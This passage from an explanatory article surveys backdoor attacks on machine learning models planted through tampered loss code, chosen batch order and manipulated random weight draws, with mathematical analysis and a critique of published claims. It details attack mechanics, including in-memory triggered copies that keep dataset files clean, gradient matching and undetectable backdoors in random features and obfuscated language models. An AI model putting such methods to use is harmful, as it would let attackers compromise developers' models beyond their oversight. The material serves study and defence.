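# Backdoors planted through training code, loss functions and batch order

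## How training code, loss and batch order determine what a model learns

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature an attacker has chosen. On all other inputs the model behaves as its developer intended, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose the backdoor.

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or altering examples in the stored training data. The standard demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which added falsely labelled images containing a trigger to a training set. The resulting street-sign classifier labelled ordinary stop signs correctly but labelled a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign.

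An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the stored data. One approach, code poisoning, alters the software that trains the model, most usefully the code that measures the model's errors. Another is to control which of the developer's examples reach the model, and when. Both depend on how training works, as a series of small updates made by software that the developer mostly did not write.

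### One training step

Suppose a program trains a classifier to sort photographs of street signs, using a large collection of labelled photographs on disk. The program repeats one short procedure many thousands of times.

The program's data loader first draws a batch, a small group of photographs with their labels. PyTorch is a widely used open-source framework. According to its data-loading documentation, *torch.utils.data* (2025), a "sampler" produces a sequence of index numbers, the loader fetches the examples with those numbers, and another function merges them into a batch. If the developer turns shuffling on, the sampler uses a pseudorandom number generator to draw a new order for every epoch, or full pass through the dataset. Augmentation code may then crop, flip or recolour the images so that the model learns to cope with variation.

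The model now runs on the batch and outputs, for each photograph, a probability for every type of sign. The loss module compares these outputs with the labels and returns a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the model was. With cross-entropy, a common criterion, the loss on one photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.6 on a stop sign, the loss is about 0.51; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. The module averages these values over the batch to get the number it returns.

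From the loss the framework computes a gradient, which states for each weight in the model how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} L\big(f_{\theta_k}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right]$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the weights at step $k$, $f_{\theta_k}(x_i)$ is the model's output on the photograph $x_i$, $y_i$ is the photograph's label, $L$ is the loss criterion, $B$ is the batch size, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It is "stochastic" because the batch is drawn at random.

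The labels influence the weights only through $L$. If the loss code returns some other quantity, the optimizer lowers that quantity instead and has no way to detect the change. The examples enter only as a sum. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, point out that individual examples are hard to recover from such a sum, so two quite different batches can push the weights in nearly the same direction. They add that SGD assumes uniform random sampling. Under that assumption, the gradient of a batch matches the gradient of the whole dataset on average, although any one batch may be far from it. They observe that people rarely test or enforce the randomness in practice.

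### Who writes the software

Few developers program these steps themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains the Transformers library, offers a ready-made training loop called *Trainer*. According to its documentation, users need only a model and a dataset to get started, and the library handles batching, shuffling, the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the weight updates.

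Even within that one library, the loss can come from several places. Hugging Face's *Subclassing Trainer methods* explains that the standard loss method uses a number that the model's own code has already computed. A developer can override the method or pass in a replacement function. For example, direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, needs a loss that the standard method cannot supply, and an add-on package provides one. Another class in that package overrides the data loader to fetch prompts for several training steps at once. Replaced loss functions and customised data loaders are therefore normal in training code, and their presence alone gives a reviewer no reason for suspicion.

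*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes industrial pipelines as a mix of open-source projects that dozens of contributors update, modules from commercial vendors, and in-house code that passes through local or outsourced build tools. According to *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024), a customised loss often runs through several separate modules, which makes it hard to read as a whole. An attacker in this setting could pose as an ordinary contributor.

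Downloaded models extend the problem because many come with their own code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half required permission to execute such code. It also cites a count of more than 45,000 repositories across five platforms with code that runs automatically when someone loads the model. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), each party relies on another to check this code: users trust the platforms' defaults, the platforms trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platforms to isolate and verify what they publish.

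### A second task in the same model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat a backdoor as a second task that the model learns alongside its main one. The backdoored model $\theta^*$ maps an input $x$ without the trigger to its correct label, $\theta^*(x) = y$, and an input $x^*$ with the trigger to the label the attacker wants, $\theta^*(x^*) = y^*$. For the sign classifier, the main task is to name the sign and the backdoor task is to answer "speed limit" whenever the sticker is present.

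Models are routinely trained for several tasks, but each task normally gets its own output layer. A backdoor task has to share the main task's output layer, so it takes the same kind of input and can only produce the same labels. In a sign classifier, for example, the backdoor can only output a type of sign. The two tasks also conflict on triggered inputs. For a stop sign with a sticker, the main task's label is "stop" and the backdoor task's label is "speed limit". An attack has to train the model to produce the backdoor label on triggered inputs without reducing its accuracy on normal ones.

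If a backdoor's trigger is a pattern of pixels, the attacker needs a way to add it to the image file after the model is in use. A physical trigger is easier to use because the attacker only has to change the scene, not the camera or the file. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face recognition system that identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as a particular authorised person.

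Other triggers already occur in ordinary inputs. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's example, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative has a backdoor that makes it classify any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. Members of the public write such reviews without knowing about the backdoor, and the attacker never alters them. This kind of trigger has to be fairly rare. If half of all reviews mentioned Ed Wood, a model that classified all of those as positive could not be accurate on reviews in general.

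NIST (2025), the US standards institute, states in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the data at test time. That is true when the trigger is a pixel pattern, but not when it is a name that reviewers write of their own accord. NIST also notes elsewhere in the taxonomy that attackers can use control of source code to plant a backdoor.

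### What different attackers can touch and see

| Attacker | Can change | Can observe | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | A small share of the stored examples | Their own contributions | The developer training on those examples |
| Author of library code | The loss computation, or other code that runs during training | Nothing of the developer's data, run or model | The developer running that code |
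| Controller of storage or sampling | Which genuine examples fill each batch, and when | The data as it passes; sometimes the model too | Training drawing its data through that component |
| Party that runs the whole training | Everything, including the final weights | Everything except the developer's private test data | The developer accepting the finished model |

The data contributor works under the tightest practical limits, because others may examine the files containing the poisoned examples. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) describes these limits for models trained on computer programs. A poisoned program must still compile, behave as the original did, and carry a trigger that is rare in natural code; otherwise the developer's filters, tests or reviewers may remove it. The contributor does not control the model's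 architecture, the optimizer or the training settings.

An attacker who writes library code avoids this inspection of examples, but sees neither the training data, the training run nor the finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such an attack blind. Their attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, which is enough to choose a sensible trigger. White pixels, for example, would be a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic. The attacker can never check whether the attack worked.

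The attacker cannot observe the training run, but the altered loss code has access to the live model, the current batch and its labels, because it needs all of them to compute the loss. Li, Zhou and colleagues rely on the same kind of access in a different setting. The developer keeps private data on a machine with no outside connection and controls every training script, but must run model code that the attacker published, and that code processes the private data as it passes through the model.

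An attacker could control storage or sampling through many components. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system that answers file requests, the disk, the software that picks random samples, the manager of a distributed storage system, and the code that fetches batches in advance. They note that different parties may run these components when the model is large. Their white-box attacker can compute with the target model, while their black-box attacker has no access to it and instead trains a stand-in, called a surrogate model, on the same batches as they go by. They say the black-box attack needs no knowledge of the dataset, but this must mean no prior knowledge, since the attacker spends the first epoch collecting the data. This attack is not blind in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's sense, and it needs somewhere to run a second training process unnoticed.

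Whoever runs the whole training has by far the most freedom. In Gu and colleagues' outsourcing scenario, a customer sends a description of the model and receives trained weights in return. The trainer may poison the data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, as long as the model has the requested architecture and is accurate enough on the customer's private test data.

The four are hard to rank from weak to strong. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by access into white-box, grey-box and black-box settings, with BadNets at one end and the code-only attack at the other. But it defines the grey-box setting as access to a small part of the data *or* to the learning algorithm. Someone who has rewritten the loss computation surely has access to the learning algorithm, so the code-only attack seems to fit the grey-box setting too.

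An attacker's access to each victim doesn't determine how many victims it can reach. Gao and colleagues judge that code poisoning assumes the least about the attacker and could affect the largest number of victims. A contributor to a popular library may harm everyone who installs the next version without seeing any of their data or training runs. A dishonest training contractor sees all of this, but harms only the customers who hired it.

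A stronger attacker does not necessarily have a weaker attacker's access. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) stresses that the blind attack fails if the loss computation has not been tampered with, while poisoned data works even when the code is clean. A company that photographs its own signs with secured cameras shuts out malicious data contributors but remains exposed to its software suppliers. An attacker who controls the disk needs neither poisoned data nor malicious loss code.

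NIST's taxonomy works better here than a ranking because it lists six attacker capabilities without ordering them. One is control of training data, which NIST defines as inserting or modifying examples. Another is control of source code, for which NIST mentions the random number generator and third-party libraries. A storage system that returns genuine records in a chosen order doesn't fit either description well.

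### Clean files and clean inputs

Suppose the developer of the sign classifier computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every image and label file before and after training, and pays people to look through the photographs for stickers and wrong labels.

If an attacker has altered the loss code, each training step begins normally. The loader delivers a genuine batch and the code computes the usual loss $\ell_m$ for the main task. Then the code copies images from the batch, draws the sticker on the copies, labels them "speed limit" and computes a second loss $\ell_{m^*}$ on them. It returns the weighted sum $\alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$, so the optimizer lowers both losses together. The poisoned images exist only in memory, for about as long as the step lasts. The model trains on thousands of false examples, but the dataset files still match their fingerprints and inspectors find nothing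 wrong in them.

An attacker who selects batches can plant a backdoor without training the model on any stickered images. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of stickered stop signs would produce, searches the developer's own photographs for a group with a similar gradient, and feeds that group to the model. Every example the model trains on is genuine and has its genuine label, so the files and the inputs are both clean.

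A more suspicious developer might log everything that enters the model, and the two attacks would leave different evidence in that log. If the loss had been altered, the log would contain stop signs with stickers and false labels. She would still have to recognise them, because honest augmentation also changes images in memory, so the log would normally differ from the files anyway. If the attack used batch selection, the log would contain nothing false, but some photographs would appear too often and others never.

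Checking the dataset establishes that the files hold what the developer collected. It can't reveal either attack, because both leave the files unchanged and instead alter how the training code computes the loss or which examples it uses for each update.

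## What mathematics shows about batch order and random numbers

Training a model twice on the same examples in different orders usually produces different final weights. Developers who shuffle their data treat the difference as harmless noise, but an attacker who controls the shuffle can pick the order whose result suits them. Mathematics shows where the difference comes from and how far an attacker can rely on it. A stronger result concerns the other random numbers used in training. In one family of models, an attacker who controls only those numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

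### Why order changes the final weights

Suppose an epoch has only two batches. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of their losses at the starting weights $\theta_1$, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the Hessians of those losses at the same point. A Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. In a model with a single weight, it is one number, the curvature of the loss.

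The first update moves the weights to $\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta g_1$. The program then computes the second batch's gradient at $\theta_2$, where it is no longer $g_2$ but approximately $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$. After the second update the weights are

$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta (g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1 .$$

If the batches arrive the other way round, the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. The middle term stays the same because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts. Shumailov and colleagues give the same expansion for an epoch of $N$ batches:

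$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1) + O(N^3 \eta^3)$$

The single sum, the first-order term, is the same for every batch order. The double sum, the second-order term, multiplies each batch's Hessian by the gradients of the batches before it, so it depends on batch order.

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch 1 has gradient $\theta - 1$, so it pulls the weight towards 1. Batch 2 has gradient $4(\theta + 1)$, so it pulls the weight four times as hard towards −1.

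| Order | After one batch | After both | First-order part | Second-order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.10 | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| 2, then 1 | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.30 | +0.04 |

The two parts add up exactly here because both losses are quadratic and there are only two steps. The combined loss is lowest at −0.6, so the order 1, 2 makes more progress in this epoch. If the program keeps alternating the two batches at the same learning rate, the weight ends up switching between about −0.57 and −0.74 and never settles at −0.6.

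Swapping two batches changes the result by $\eta^2 (H_2 g_1 - H_1 g_2)$. This difference is zero if the batches are identical and tends to grow as they become less alike. Halving the learning rate $\eta$ quarters this difference but only halves the first-order term.

The expansion is accurate only when $N\eta$, multiplied by the typical curvature, is small. Shumailov and colleagues trained some of their image models at a learning rate of 0.1. With 50,000 images in batches of 32, an epoch has about 1,560 batches, so $N\eta$ is about 156. Unless the curvature is tiny, the terms the expansion leaves out may be larger than those it keeps. The expansion shows why order matters but can't predict how much damage a given order would do to a deep network.

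### When sorting the data slows training

Shumailov and colleagues also derive a condition under which a sorted order is certain to raise the second-order term. They assume a one-weight model trained with very small steps. The batch gradients are independent draws from one distribution with a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the curvature always lies between two positive numbers, $m$ and $M$. The attacker presents the batches from largest gradient to smallest.

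The argument compares the second-order term, averaged over all pairs of batches, under the two orders. In a random order, the earlier batch of a pair has an average gradient of $\mu$, so the averaged term is at most $\mu M$. In the sorted order, the earlier batch always has the larger gradient of the two. Its average is $\mu + \sigma K$, where $K$ is the expected value of the larger of two random draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean. The averaged term is then at least $m(\mu + \sigma K)$. Sorting is therefore certain to raise the term if

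$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\, K \;\ge\; \frac{M}{m} - 1 .$$

For normally distributed gradients, $K = 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, and the condition becomes $\sigma/\mu \ge 1.77\,(M/m - 1)$. (The theorem as printed has $K$ on the wrong side of the inequality, but its proof and the normal case both give the form used here.) The spread of the gradients must be at least 0.18 times their mean if the largest curvature is 10% above the smallest, and about 16 times their mean if the largest is ten times the smallest. The condition is easier to meet late in training, when the average gradient approaches zero but individual gradients still vary.

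When the average gradient is positive, the first-order term moves the weight down and the second-order term pushes it back up, so a larger second-order term slows the epoch's progress. The condition also suggests that reordering finished batches should do less harm than sorting individual examples into new batches, because averaging 32 random examples leaves $\mu$ unchanged but divides $\sigma$ by about 5.7.

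The condition shows only that one term grows in a model with one weight and positive curvature, when steps are so small that the term has little effect compared with the first-order term. A deep network has millions of weights, and its loss curves downwards in some directions. The condition therefore does not prove Shumailov and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can break learning by changing the order of the data.

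The attack that Shumailov and colleagues ran also differs from the one in the proof, because it sorts examples by their loss, which takes less computation than the gradient. In the published version of the paper, they acknowledge that a large loss may not always mean a large gradient. The proof also sorts gradients by sign as well as size, but the loss doesn't indicate the gradient's sign, so two examples with equally high losses can push a weight in opposite directions.

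### Whether a bad order can stop training altogether

A separate argument concerns convergence, the tendency of training to approach a point where the gradient is zero. Let $L$ be the loss on the whole dataset, $L^*$ its lowest value, and $C$ a limit on how fast its gradient can change. Let $G^2$ be the mean squared size of a batch gradient. If the attacker biases the choice of batches, let $b_k$ be the difference between the expected batch gradient at step $k$ and the true gradient. After $t$ steps, the smallest expected squared gradient that training has reached is at most

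$$\frac{L(\theta_1) - L^*}{\eta t} + \frac{C \eta}{2} G^2 - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla L(\theta_k)^\top b_k \right].$$

The developer can make the first two terms as small as they like by using a low learning rate and enough steps. The third term is zero if the batches are truly random. If the attacker keeps choosing batches whose gradient errors point opposite to the true gradient, the third term stays positive, and more steps or a lower learning rate may not remove it.

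This is only an upper limit, so the gradient may still shrink even if the limit doesn't. The argument also fits batch replacement better than batch reordering and reshuffling, which use every example exactly once per epoch. In those two attacks, a batch that errs in one direction leaves behind examples that err in the other, and at fixed weights these errors cancel exactly over the epoch. The cancellation is incomplete only because the weights move during the epoch, and a lower learning rate reduces that movement. To maintain a lasting bias, an attacker needs batch replacement, which can repeat some examples and omit others.

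Research on training without an attacker supports this distinction. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* (2022) compares earlier bounds for smooth losses that need not be convex, which is the closest case to a neural network. With $N$ examples and $T$ epochs, the bound for a fresh random shuffle every epoch shrinks in proportion to $1/(N^{1/3}T^{2/3})$, while the bound for the worst possible order shrinks in proportion to $1/T^{2/3}$. For 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the worst order would need about 220 times as many epochs to reach the same bound. Training still converges with the worst order if the developer sets the learning rate as the theory requires.

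*Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (2023) constructs a convex problem on which, after $K$ passes through $n$ examples, no sequence of orders can reduce the error faster than in proportion to $1/(n^2K^2)$. According to *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025), an ordering method called GraB provably beats random shuffling and is optimal in theory among methods that use each example once per epoch. Honest developers therefore have reasons to choose a non-random order, so finding one in a training log does not prove an attack.

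None of these bounds rules out a backdoor. They concern how quickly the gradient or the loss falls on the training data, and a backdoored model can have a very low loss on clean data.

### A demonstration with two weights

Shumailov and colleagues illustrated the convergence problem by fitting a straight line. They generated points from $y = 2x + 17$ with noise of standard deviation 1, and trained a model with two weights, the slope and the intercept, to recover the line.

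When the program used one point per update in random order, the model reached the best fit. When it sorted the points by error, the weights swung around the best fit without reaching it. Raising the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ made the swings in the intercept much larger. When the program grouped the points into batches of four and reordered only the batches, the swings shrank and the weights converged.

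The results match the expansion, in which smaller steps and more averaging both weaken the effect of order. Shumailov and colleagues take them as evidence that the weakness comes from the optimization method, not from the excess weights of modern networks. That seems right for slowed or disrupted training, but the demonstration has no bearing on backdoors, because a line with two weights has no spare capacity to hide a second task.

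### Imitating a poisoned batch with clean examples

To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to steer the weights towards a particular behaviour, which is harder than keeping them from settling. Shumailov and colleagues do this by gradient matching, the search for clean examples whose gradient resembles that of a batch with triggers and false labels. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the clean batch $X_i$ that minimises

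$$\left\| \nabla L(\hat{X}, \theta_k) - \nabla L(X_i, \theta_k) \right\|^p$$

where $\hat{X}$ is the poisoned batch and $\theta_k$ is the model's current weights. If the two gradients are equal, plain SGD makes the same update as it would have made on the poisoned batch.

Finding the best match is impractical because 50,000 images allow about $10^{115}$ different batches of 32. Shumailov and colleagues instead draw 300 batches at random and use the closest one, measuring distance with $p = 2$. They report that the model still learns the backdoor from imperfect matches over several batches.

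They also estimate how many random draws a good match needs. For a model with one weight, they assume that batch gradients follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $q$ be the probability that one random batch falls within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the target gradient, and let $p$ now stand for the risk of failure that the attacker accepts. The number of draws needed is

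$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln (1 - q)} .$$

For a 95% chance of drawing a value within $0.01\sigma$ of the target, about 370 draws are needed if the target is at the mean, about 2,800 if it is two standard deviations away, and about 1.1 million if it is four away. A poisoned batch is likely to be a distant target, because a model without the backdoor fails to predict most of the false labels, and large errors usually produce large gradients.

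Larger batches make distant targets harder to reach. The normal approximation depends on each batch averaging many examples, but averaging also pulls the batch gradients closer together. If a target is one standard deviation from the mean for single examples, it is about 5.7 standard deviations from the mean for batches of 32. Matching it with the same relative tolerance takes about 3.3 billion draws.

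### Can clean batches teach a model anything?

Shumailov and colleagues claim that their attacker can "introduce arbitrary behaviors into any models learned with stochastic gradient descent". Their mathematics doesn't establish this, for two reasons.

One is the paper's own condition that the covariance matrix of the gradients must be non-singular, which means that clean gradients must vary in every direction, with no direction fixed by the others. In the paper's example, every clean gradient has the form $(x, 2x)$ and the target is $(1, 1)$. The second coordinate is always twice the first, however many draws the attacker makes, so the gaps between a draw and the target in the two coordinates always add up to at least 0.5.

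Deep networks violate this condition whenever they have more weights than training examples. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so the gradients of batches drawn from $N$ examples can vary in at most $N - 1$ independent directions. ResNet-18, one of the image models in the paper's experiments, has about 11 million weights, and its training set had 50,000 images. At any point in training, the gradients of clean batches can therefore vary in less than 0.5% of the directions in which the weights can move, so the covariance matrix must be singular.

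The other problem is in the bound for models with several weights. Shumailov and colleagues calculate how many draws each coordinate of the gradient needs, with an adjusted risk of failure, and take the largest number. With that many draws, each coordinate probably has some batch that matches it, but different coordinates may have different matching batches. The attack needs a single batch that matches all the coordinates at once.

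The table compares the two requirements in the easiest case, where the coordinates are independent and the target is at the mean of each. The tolerance is 0.01 standard deviations per coordinate, with 95% confidence.

| Coordinates | Draws by the published formula | Draws for one batch to match every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 370 | about 370 |
| 2 | about 460 | about 47,000 |
| 10 | about 660 | about $3 \times 10^{21}$ |

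The formula grows slowly because it does not multiply the probabilities. With millions of coordinates, finding a close match by random sampling is infeasible.

For some models and triggers, no choice of clean batches can plant a backdoor. In a linear classifier, each pixel has its own weight, and the gradient for that weight is the model's error multiplied by the pixel's brightness. Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with a brightness of zero, in every clean photograph. Every clean batch then gives that pixel's weight a gradient of zero, so the attacker can't train the model to respond when the pixel lights up.

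The attack may still work on deep networks, because the clean batch's gradient doesn't have to match the poisoned batch's closely. If $g^*$ is the gradient of the poisoned batch and $g$ is the gradient of the clean batch the attacker chose, one small update on the clean batch with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the backdoor task by about $-\eta\, g^{*\top} g$. Any clean batch for which $g^{*\top} g$ is positive therefore teaches the model a little of the backdoor. The trigger may also resemble things in the clean data. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, apply the same weights at every position, so bright patches elsewhere in an image help to train the weights that respond to a bright corner.

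Whether enough clean batches push the model toward the backdoor therefore depends on the model, the data and the trigger. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, one of the two image triggers worked far better than the other.

### A backdoor in the random draws

A random number generator can supply a model's starting weights as well as the order of its data. Most models start from random weights, and some keep part of them unchanged throughout training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in these unchanged weights. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company could then sell a service that tells rejected applicants which small details to change to get approved.

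Their main result concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random cosine functions and then trains a simple linear classifier on the outputs. For an input $x$ made up of $d$ numbers, the classifier is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big( 2\pi ( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i ) \big) \right).$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\langle g_i, x \rangle$ is the result of multiplying each number by the matching entry of the input $x$ and adding the products. Each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The sign of the weighted sum decides between the two answers, such as "approve" and "reject". Training sets the weights $w_i$ but never changes $g_i$ or $b_i$.

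The attacker picks a secret list of $d$ numbers, the key, then draws each $g_i$ from a distribution slightly different from the honest one, so that $\langle g_i, \text{key} \rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. The attacker otherwise follows the honest procedure on the honest data.

The attacker can activate the backdoor on almost any input by adding the key to it. This adds nearly a half-integer inside the bracket of every cosine, which becomes nearly an odd number of half-turns when multiplied by $2\pi$. An odd number of half-turns reverses the sign of a cosine, so every feature changes sign. The weighted sum of the features then changes sign too, and "reject" becomes "approve".

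The proof assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero for valid inputs. Otherwise the small errors in the half-integers could prevent an input near the boundary from flipping. If only some inputs satisfy this assumption, the guarantee still holds for those inputs.

### Why inspecting the weights doesn't help

The attacker's lists of numbers look like draws from a normal distribution in every direction except the key's. Along that direction they cluster in evenly spaced bands, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". An examiner who knew the key would see the bands at once, but one without it would have to find that single direction in a space with many dimensions.

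Goldwasser and colleagues use reduction, the standard method in cryptography, to prove that this search is hard. Suppose someone had an efficient test that distinguished backdoored classifiers from clean ones. They could take vectors of unknown origin, use them as the $g_i$, train a classifier honestly on top, and apply the test. The result would show whether the vectors were normal draws or pancakes. Bruna and colleagues had already shown that anyone who could tell the two apart efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems include estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid and finding a set of short, independent steps between points.

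The assumption is that at least one of these two problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. If the assumption holds, no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than guessing whether a large enough classifier has the backdoor, even with the architecture, all the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves. The backdoor therefore cannot measurably lower accuracy, since an accuracy test would then detect it.

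This attack requires less tampering than the attacks on loss code and batches, since the attacker interferes only with the random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could demand proof that the company ran exactly the agreed algorithm and data, and still receive a backdoored classifier. The proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

However, anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker alters it can recover the backdoor's key by subtracting one version from the other, and can then use the key on any other input.

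### What doesn't carry over to deep networks

The proof requires the random layer to stay as the attacker drew it. An ordinary deep network also starts with random weights, but SGD changes them in every layer. If the key has a length of 6.3, moving a $g_i$ by only 0.08 along the direction of the key changes their dot product from a half-integer to a whole number, and that feature no longer flips. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive further training. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It relies on a different hardness assumption, and its hidden layer also stays random.

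The attacker also has to add exact amounts to particular numbers in the input, which suits digital images or loan records but not a sticker on a road sign or a name in a film review. The key can be sparse, and one choice of settings gives a key that changes only 100 numbers in an input of 10,000. But the hard lattice problem then has only about 100 dimensions instead of 10,000, so making the key less conspicuous also makes the problem easier for an examiner to solve.

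Another construction in the same paper works on any classifier, including deep networks. The attacker adds a component that checks part of the input for a valid digital signature and controls the output when it finds one. Nobody without the signing key can find an input that activates it. The attacker must control the finished model, not only the random draws, and the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to examiners who can't look inside the model.

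### Later tests and extensions

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random-feature backdoor with two standard Python numerical libraries. Their classifier had 64 inputs, 1,200 random features and a key that changed 10 inputs. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of its predictions. The rate was this low because the code used the loosest permitted tolerance around the half-integers, and a tighter tolerance raised it above 99.7%. They also found that the original proof doesn't carefully justify its choice of tolerance, although a tight enough one repairs the argument.

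In a control from the same experiment, adding a random false key reversed 49% of predictions. The real key gave the attacker control over the outcome, but the classifier was already fragile to random changes of this kind.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests on the backdoored and clean classifiers and found no differences between them. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. They confirmed that the tests also found no difference between two clean classifiers, but they don't report trying the tests on a backdoor that should have been caught. None of the six tests checks for bands along an unknown direction. The hardness proof applies as the number of dimensions grows, but their keys changed at most 40 inputs, and they state that their results don't show these sizes to be secure.

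The theoretical assumption has become somewhat safer. Collins and colleagues cite a later proof by Vafa and colleagues (2022) that the pancake problem is hard as long as the lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers, even if quantum computers can solve them easily.

A client might try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One method is smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for outputs between −1 and 1, the smoothed answers to two inputs a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $3.84\, r/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.25, $s$ must be about 15 times the size of the attacker's change. That much noise may destroy the model's accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a larger key. Smoothing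 looks especially unpromising for a classifier like the one Collins and colleagues built, because a random change the size of the key alters its normal answers.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to models trained by any method, including language models. Its backdoors are undetectable to an examiner with full access to the model, and seeing them in use doesn't help anyone else activate them. The result requires the honest training process to end with obfuscation, a cryptographic step that scrambles a program while preserving what it computes. An examiner therefore expects even an honest model to be scrambled, and the scrambling hides the backdoor. Tampering with the random draws alone would not be enough for this attack, because the attacker must control the obfuscation step, as whoever delivers the finished model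 does.

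## Experiments that plant backdoors through the loss computation

An attacker who can edit the loss code can plant a backdoor by adding a second task to the loss, without a cryptographic construction or closely matched gradients. The main difficulty for a blind attacker is balancing the two tasks in code written before any victim runs it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described such an attack in 2020, tested it on image and text classifiers, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. Later researchers applied related methods to text generators, preference training and game-playing agents, though not always with a blind attacker.

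### What the altered loss code does

Because the attack is blind, its code can't be tailored to one victim's data, model or training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. It uses one general rule, $\mu$, to add the trigger to an input and another, $\nu$, to supply the attacker's label.

For a pixel trigger, $\mu$ draws the pattern over the image and $\nu$ always returns the same label. When the trigger is a name in a film review, $\mu$ replaces a random part of the text with the name. The rule $\nu$ can also calculate the new label from the old one, so a backdoor can do more than force a single answer.

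The altered code applies both rules to copies of each batch it attacks. The weighted sum it returns is then

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\, L\big(\theta(x),\, y\big) + \alpha_1\, L\big(\theta(\mu(x)),\, \nu(x, y)\big).$$

The coefficients $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ set how much each task counts. An optional third term trains the model to evade backdoor detectors.

Many image models contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their values using averages over the current batch. A batch of images that all carry the same label can distort those averages, so the attack code can check for such layers and, if it finds them, add the trigger to only some of the copies.

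The attack code doesn't change the optimizer, the architecture or the loss criterion. It can compute gradients for its own use, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume it can't apply them because it has no access to the optimizer. PyTorch doesn't enforce that limit. Code with access to the model can overwrite the weights directly, so a real attacker would have more freedom than they assume.

### Balancing two tasks without seeing the result

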